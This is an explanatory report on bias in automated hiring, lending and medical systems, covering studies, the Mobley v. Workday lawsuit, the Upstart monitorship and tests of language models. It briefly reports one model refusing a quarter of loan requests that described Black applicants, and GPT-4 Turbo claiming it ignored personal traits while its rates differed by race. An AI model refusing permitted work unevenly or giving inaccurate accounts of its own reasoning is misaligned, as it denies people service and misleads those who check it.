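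In the second experiment, evaluators rated women lower than men when they had no AI scores, but seeing each applicant's score closed this gap. Together, the two effects more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants in some cases. The researchers calculated that using the AI tool would lead to fewer women among the top applicants than using no AI only if the tool were substantially biased against women. They measured applications and evaluations, not who got a job.

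LinkedIn has tested a correction on a much larger scale. Recruiters who search the site are most likely to message the candidates near the top of the results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. If 40% of the people who match a search are women, the software reorders the results so that about four of the first ten, and ten of the first 25, are women. Within each sex, candidates with higher scores still come first.

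In a live trial, this reordering nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results and caused no significant change in LinkedIn's business measures. The company then introduced it for recruiters worldwide. It moves women up and men down in searches that had ranked women too low, and does the reverse where men had ranked too low. But the method only reorders candidates who already match the search. If women are less likely to list a skill that recruiters search for, it can't add the women who are left out. The trial also didn't show whether more women were hired.

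### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Companies that sell hiring tools often point out that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if the person notices when the tool is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

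Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the system favoured one group, whether white or non-white, people chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job.

This fits the results from Avery and colleagues, whose evaluators also moved towards the tool's judgement. That helped women because the tool's scores were less biased than the evaluators. A person who tends to defer to a tool will pass on its biases along with any improvement. However, the simulated system was deliberately biased, and the participants had no job to fill. A recruiter who will have to work with the person hired may be more careful.

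### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit may show how far a seller of hiring software is responsible for the software's effects. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours.

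Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' current staff, which could reproduce the pattern seen at Amazon. Workday disputes this. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Mobley also argues that software could infer his race from the historically Black college he attended, his age from his graduation year, and his disability from personality tests.

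Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants and that it doesn't train them to use or identify protected traits. The tools could still use proxies for those traits, such as Mobley's college, Morehouse. Morehouse was one of the two colleges that raised candidates' chances in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, but they tested general-purpose chatbots, so their result is weak evidence about Workday's tools.

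Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case depends largely on disparate impact. The federal government's retreat from that theory doesn't end the lawsuit, because private individuals brought it.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants can sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software, but not as an employment agency |
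| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join a collective age claim, at least provisionally |
| June 2026 | Workday doesn't have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law can go ahead |
| July 2026 | Workday can't immediately appeal a ruling that allows applicants to bring age claims based on disparate impact |

The "agent" ruling matters most for other software companies. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The California ruling extends the same idea. Workday can be directly liable under state law for what it does on an employer's behalf, even when the applicant lives outside California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal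 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

The age claim is less secure. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have read the age discrimination law as protecting employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed with that reading, but a higher court could still side with Workday.

Another limit of private audits is that courts may let companies withhold the results. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-test data, so the company may never have to show the plaintiffs some of the best evidence about its tools. The publication requirement in New York's Local Law 144 doesn't cover every test a software company runs for its lawyers.

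In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to say what caused the rejections.

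Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity doesn't rule out an effect. If a feature raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95%, most would have been rejected either way, and their accounts would look much the same. Detecting the difference would require results for all applicants, including those who were hired.

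No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both pending motions on 9 March 2027.

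## How does automated lending treat minority borrowers, and what narrows the gap?

A lender can treat a group badly by refusing people who would have repaid, by charging them more than their risk justifies, or by judging their risk less accurately. A change that improves one of these can worsen another. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same for them. Where lenders used automated underwriting, in which software assesses the application, the gap in access was smaller but the gap in cost was slightly larger.

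### Prices and approvals

Two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages and bear most of the loss if the borrower defaults. Lenders therefore have little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers nevertheless paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, both on these mortgages and on those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The paper estimated the total extra cost at over $450 million a year.

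Online fintech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on the guaranteed loans. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An algorithm that isn't given borrowers' race could still produce a gap, for example by charging more to people who seem unlikely to shop around.

In a 2019 working paper with the same title, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the price gap at 0.079 percentage points for home buyers, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. They also estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals.

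Other researchers think discrimination explains much less of the racial gap in mortgage denials. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, differences in credit scores, debt and other risk factors explain most of it. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of that. Minority applicants were also less likely to get approval from the government's automated systems, which don't consider race. Replacing a biased loan officer with software can therefore remove the officer's bias but leave the larger part of the gap, which comes from differences in risk factors.

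### Who gains from a better model?

Machine learning can find patterns that simpler credit models miss. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both kinds of model and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

This can happen without any error. Suppose an old model assigns a 5% risk of default to everyone in two groups of 100 people. A new model correctly separates these 200 people into 100 with a 3% risk and 100 with a 7% risk. If 60 of the safer people are in group A and 40 are in group B, the average estimated risk falls to 4.6% for group A and rises to 5.4% for group B. A lender that sets prices by risk will now charge group B more on average than group A, although it used to charge both groups the same.

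The new model can still help group B get loans. If the lender refused anyone with a risk above 4%, it would turn down all 200 people under the old model but accept 40 from group B under the new one. In a VoxEU article, Fuster and colleagues describe a similar split in their simulation of lenders' decisions. Machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages but made the interest rates on those mortgages more unequal.

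Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the fact that a flexible model more accurately captures how inputs other than race relate to default, rather than to its ability to infer race from those inputs. Hiding race more thoroughly would therefore not have prevented most of the change.

### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined how accurately credit scores predict default by linking the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on property, mortgages and demographics. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers judged them by whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

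In one study, the credit score VantageScore 3.0 was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants. The study measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays.

Blattner and Nelson found that changing the scoring model did little to narrow the gap in accuracy, whether they trained a separate model for each group or gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training. About half of the gap came from the credit files themselves. Many applicants in these groups had "thin" files, with few loans or only a few years of history, while others had past defaults or had held few types of loan.

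A fairness constraint can't supply information that is missing from applicants' files. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay. Group A's files are detailed enough for the lender to identify those 80 and approve them. Group B's files contain so little information that all 100 applicants look the same, with an 80% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses everyone.

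If a rule required equal selection rates, the lender would have to approve 80 people from group B at random. On average, 64 would repay and 16 would default. Another 16 reliable borrowers in group B would still go without a loan, and the 16 who defaulted could end up worse off than if they had been refused.

Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending to estimate what would happen if credit scores were equally precise for every group. The gaps in approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who already made economic sense to approve. These results are simulated, and they don't identify where lenders could find the information needed to make scores more precise. Thin credit files also tend to stay thin, because people who are refused loans can't use them to build a repayment record.

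### Language models as underwriters

Lenders could also ask a large language model to assess an application. Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested this with 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They made six versions of each application, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or deny each loan and choose an interest rate.

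The researchers then repeated the test with less direct signals of race and with instructions meant to prevent bias. Every gap in the table disadvantages Black applicants or cities with more Black residents.

| Version of the test | Approval gap, in percentage points | Interest rate gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Typically Black or white names instead | 1.3 | 0.10 |
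| Cities with the most or fewest Black residents instead | No clear gap | 0.06 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No clear gap | 0.14 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to obey fair-lending laws | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |

When the application stated race, being Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score did for a white applicant. The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. A Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and a $334,000 loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower.

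These gaps didn't reflect a real difference in risk, since Black and white borrowers in a separate set of approved loans had similar rates of late payment. When the researchers withheld race, the model's interest rates showed no racial gap after adjustment for credit risk, but adding race brought the gap back. GPT-4 Turbo's output had also stated that the model didn't consider personal characteristics when evaluating loans, so asking a model whether it discriminates is a poor test.

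The instruction to "use no bias" narrowed the gap by lowering average interest rates for both groups, by about 0.11 points for white applicants and 0.32 points for Black applicants. A lender would have to decide whether it could afford those lower rates.

Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more between models, and one small Llama model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests that described the applicant as Black, but nearly all of those that described the applicant as white. A lender that counted only completed decisions would miss this difference.

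These models date from 2023 and 2024, and models released in 2026 may behave differently. In the hiring experiments by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model favoured white names, but most newer ones favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. The remedy may also not work on more detailed loan applications, because Bowen and colleagues used a short, plain list of facts about each loan. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions stopped working once the hiring task included ordinary details about the employer.

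### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender with an ordinary credit model can look for another that predicts about as well but produces a smaller gap between groups. The idea comes from disparate impact law. If a practice disadvantages a protected group, the lender must show that it serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

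Less discriminatory models are often available because many models can predict an outcome almost equally well. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call this "model multiplicity" in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Two models with the same overall accuracy may reject different people, and one may reject far fewer from a minority group. Black and colleagues therefore argue that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models in housing, employment and credit.

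In a typical search, the developer trains many models, varying their settings and leaving out different combinations of inputs. None of them uses race as an input. The developer then measures each model's accuracy and the gap between groups, discards models that are too inaccurate, and chooses among the rest. The lender might, for example, accept a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy.

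| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 85.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Option 1 | 84.8% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Option 2 | 84.3% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Option 3 | 84.9% | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Option 4 | 81.0% | 55% | 54% | 0.98 |

Option 4 has the smallest gap but loses too much accuracy. Option 2 is the best of the others, since it approves eight more people in every 100 from group B and only one fewer in every 100 from group A. Option 3 has almost the same impact ratio as option 2, but achieves it only by approving fewer people from group A.

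Lenders vary widely in how thoroughly they search for fairer models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers, including some from the advocacy group Upturn, interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Other searches were less thorough, and participants complained that regulators had never said exactly how to test.

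The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". Some lenders accept a loss of one or two points, while others accept any model that does better than an earlier version of their system.

### Proving that no alternative exists

Training a few thousand models can turn up a less discriminatory alternative but can't show that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can do both for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It searches all such models for the one with the smallest gap between groups, for instance in how often each group's reliable borrowers are refused.

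The method doesn't require equal accuracy. Instead, an alternative must not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay or approve a larger share of those who would default. This is because the two mistakes don't cost the same. If a lender loses L on a default and earns R on a repaid loan, it makes money on average only when

chance of repayment ≥ L/(L + R)

If a lender loses $9,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, the cutoff for approval is a 90% chance of repayment. A model that approved ten more borrowers who repay and ten more who default would be as accurate as one that refused all 20, but it would lose the lender $80,000.

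Gillis and colleagues tested the method on real consumer-finance datasets and found less discriminatory alternatives across a range of prediction tasks. This suggests that some lending gaps are unnecessary even by the lender's own standards. If the method finds no such alternative, a lender can use that result in its defence, but a more complex model might still be less discriminatory, and the result doesn't apply to a different group of applicants. The tests used stored data, so they didn't change anyone's loan.

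### Can a lender rely on the result?

A search may select a model partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and chance typically moves each measurement up or down by 0.03. If those errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 will appear to have a ratio of about 0.85. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but a developer should still test the selected model on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it.

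The search also costs money for computing and for staff to check the results. Even a small loss of accuracy can reduce profits. Lenders often don't know applicants' race and have to estimate it. These estimates may be so unreliable for smaller groups, such as Native Americans, that lenders can't include those groups at all.

Using race to choose between models also raises a legal question. US law generally forbids a lender from using race as an input to a credit model. The chosen model doesn't do this, but the developer chose it partly because of its effects on racial groups, which an opponent could call intentional discrimination. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam because of the race of the firefighters who passed. A lender can reply that it chooses the model before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result they have already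 earned.

Courts have given little guidance because they rarely reach the question of less discriminatory alternatives in lending cases. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that regulators have at times encouraged lenders to search for them anyway. That pressure has weakened since the 2026 change to Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination.

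### Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, whose model assesses personal loans for banks and investors. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records, partly to help people with little credit history. In 2020 the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model.

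Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that the average for minority-serving colleges equaled the average for other colleges.

Relman Colfax, the fair lending monitor for Upstart Network's lending model, found no evidence that any single input was acting as a close proxy for race or sex. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the monitor's threshold for concern. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two of the alternative models the monitor found.

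| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Small enough to meet the 90% threshold |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor estimated that Upstart's error could easily vary by 10 points, so it considered Model 2 a realistic alternative and Model 4 too inaccurate. Model 2 also predicted default just as well. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's current model is exactly right about every borrower, which the monitor knew was false.

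Another test showed that a model's accuracy advantage can be partly luck. The monitor trained a standard model and a less discriminatory one on older loans. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The comparison wasn't entirely clean, because the monitor had used some later data to decide which inputs to remove.

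Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on future versions. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of its recommendations, but not the one about how much accuracy to give up.

Suppose the current model's error varies between 90 and 110 from one sample of borrowers to the next, and an alternative is 5 points worse on every sample. Upstart compares the two models directly, so it would find the alternative worse and reject it. The monitor would accept the alternative, because an error of 105 is within the current model's normal range. Upstart's test is better at detecting a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business.

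The choice largely determines whether a search for a fairer model can change anything. Developers train the current model to maximize the chosen measure of accuracy, so a fairer model will usually score slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that under a strict standard, lenders would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and even an elaborate search could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible.

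Upstart has since introduced adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps reduce them during training. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this as a way to improve fairness while keeping predictions accurate. The monitor didn't verify the results. Upstart planned to use the method mainly when a group's impact ratio fell below 0.80, rather than the monitor's threshold of 0.90. The public reports don't show whether more Black applicants received loans because of the monitoring.

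### Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

One of its models used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment history could get different offers because borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

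Earnest also used what the state called a "knockout rule" to reject some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) explains that such rules rejected people early in a three-stage process. A fairer scoring model would not help applicants already rejected by an earlier rule, so a lender has to test the whole process.

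Earnest agreed to stop using both the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. The case relied partly on state consumer protection law, so states can still bring similar cases after a federal retreat. The settlement didn't require a court to decide whether the allegations were true, and it is unclear whether Black and Hispanic applicants have received more loans or better terms since.

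## How have medical algorithms failed some patients, and what fixed them?

A patient's need for care is harder to measure than whether a borrower repaid a loan, so developers of medical algorithms have to predict a measurable substitute. In the best-known case of bias in a medical algorithm, they predicted the cost of the patient's care.

### Sicker patients with the same score

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places in these programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

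*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products, using scores and later medical records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

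Black patients in effect had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for automatic selection. At the cutoff, they averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit comparing scores with costs would have found the score well calibrated.

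But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive. An accurate forecast of cost will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

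### What a different target changed

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the next two in line were equally ill. No real model could match this, because the swaps rely on patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict.

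In a more realistic test, the researchers kept the same kind of data and training method and changed only what the models were trained to predict. They trained three models on two-thirds of the records and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
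|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, but the patients it selected accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is what these programmes can reduce. The number of places was the same, so some white patients lost theirs. The places went to people who were sicker on average, so this wasn't levelling down.

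Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, their share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the people with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A count of chronic illnesses isn't a perfect target either, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. A model trained on diagnoses could still underestimate their needs. Developers can at least compare possible targets before building a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for this called AEquity and tests it on the same choice between cost and illness. AEquity needed only 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased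 target.

### The manufacturer's response

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. The researchers kept working with the company, without pay, to include the improvement in a future version.

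This is strong evidence that the correction works on a large set of records from outside the original hospital. The paper predates any release of the correction, however, so it can't show whether more Black patients received help. The harm it documents is that the old score, while in daily use, ranked some patients too low for extra care. It didn't measure what happened to the health of those who missed out.

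### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

Changing the target is harder for software that reads medical images. A hospital can replace cost with the records of illness it already has, but an X-ray model usually learns from radiologists' reports, and nobody has better answers for hundreds of thousands of old images.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totalling about 708,000 chest X-rays. They measured how often a model labelled an ill patient "no finding", meaning no disease detected. If a clinic used such a model to decide which X-rays doctors read first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

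In the only collection that recorded race and type of insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes. They often missed it even more in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in white women. In another collection, however, men and patients over 80 fared worst, though it had few images of patients over 80.

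The models were less accurate for the underserved groups, and they also wrongly reported disease less often in healthy people from those groups, so they tended to classify these patients as healthy.

Some of this may be because disease is more common in some groups than in others. Young people are less likely to be ill, so a model with a single cutoff will label more of them healthy, including more of those who are ill. The results for age and sex fit this explanation. The models missed a larger share of ill women and young people, but a "no finding" label was more likely to be correct for these groups than for men and older people. Chouldechova found the same conflict between error rates and precision in COMPAS.

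The radiologists' reports may be biased too. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, a model will learn to do the same, and a test that treats their reports as correct won't detect the missed cases. The true gaps could therefore be wider than the measured ones.

A more recent study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a newer kind of model, trained on both images and text, with board-certified radiologists on five datasets. The gaps between groups were consistently larger for the model than for the radiologists. The model also missed more disease in women, younger people and Black patients, particularly Black women. Replacing radiologists with this model could therefore widen the gaps even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

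### Why a corrected model can fail at another hospital

Image models can infer a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray far better than radiologists can, and a model may use this information as a shortcut when making a diagnosis. Suppose most older patients at one hospital have an enlarged heart and few younger patients do. A model can improve its accuracy by predicting "enlarged" more often when an X-ray looks like an older person's, but it will then miss more of the younger patients who have the condition.

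Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the patient trait and the training method. The more information about patients' age, sex or race they could recover from inside a model, the larger its gap in missed diagnoses between patient groups tended to be. The correlation was above 0.8 in the clearest cases.

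Corrections worked well on other X-rays from the same hospital. An ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Giving some groups more weight in training, or training the model to hide patients' age, could close this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But when Yang and colleagues equalised errors for the "no finding" label, gaps in calibration grew.

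Yang and colleagues then tried the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but the same wasn't true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait they tested, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was weak.

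This can happen because differences in equipment, patients and disease rates make a model less reliable at a new hospital, and one group may be affected more than another. A model trained on the Californian X-rays misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The original fairness test was sound, but its result applied only to the patients in it. Similarly, the biases in Amsterdam's Smart Check reversed on new applicants.

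Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model that contained the least information about patients' demographics produced smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This may be a bad idea when a demographic trait affects the disease, as sex does with breast cancer. Yang and colleagues also noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require developers to test clinical AI on outside data. A hospital that buys a model would therefore need to keep measuring the model's errors on its own patients.

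### The same symptoms, described differently

Doctors and patients can also ask a language model for advice, and the request may mention the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers at its medical school in New York. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Each case had 32 versions that, as in the hiring experiments, differed only in the description of the person.

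When the description said a patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation, even when these weren't clinically necessary, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The researchers' paper in *Nature Medicine* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

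Extra care can harm patients as well as help them. Faster treatment may help a homeless patient, but an unnecessary procedure carries risks. A mental health referral can distract from a physical illness and may also discourage people from seeking help. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* cites figures showing that 18% of LGBTQIA+ people avoid care because they fear mistreatment.

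The size of the effect varies with the cases tested. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models assessed patients with bowel complaints. Their odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for a Black transgender woman as for a patient with no such description, and 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of the comparison patients, odds 1.5 times as high would mean recommending one for about 27% of Black transgender women.

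All of these cases were written or adapted for experiments. They show how a model's advice changes, but no patient received the advice, and a doctor might have ignored it.

### Do newer models do better?

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Mount Sinai experiment with 500 of these emergency cases and found that GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels in every case, whatever their symptoms, compared with 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups with GPT-4o.

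Tests of race and sex alone have had more encouraging results. Doctors in the United States give minority patients less treatment for pain than white patients, and early language models such as GPT-3 also treated groups differently. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes signalling them only through a name. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences in the main test was statistically significant. The models' ratings of pain were almost identical across groups.

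The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise. In an earlier part of the study, which tested four models, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same white male patients, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.

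Language models can also give different answers to the same question, and careless testers can mistake this for bias. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a medical AI agent took a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the question was about controlled drugs. In their own earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of urgency decisions, depending on the model. Random variation might explain much of the 9.9%, but it is unlikely to explain the 43.8%.

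Other studies of urgency still find gaps, mostly in older models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* used a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. One of its models gave American Indian men an average of 3.18 and Black men 2.93 for the same cases. In a busy emergency department, a quarter-level difference could change who is seen first. By contrast, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 test on dental X-rays, found tiny effects. Describing a patient as female changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's prognosis by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

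The test closest to everyday use examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 responses to 60 invented cases. The system recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them.

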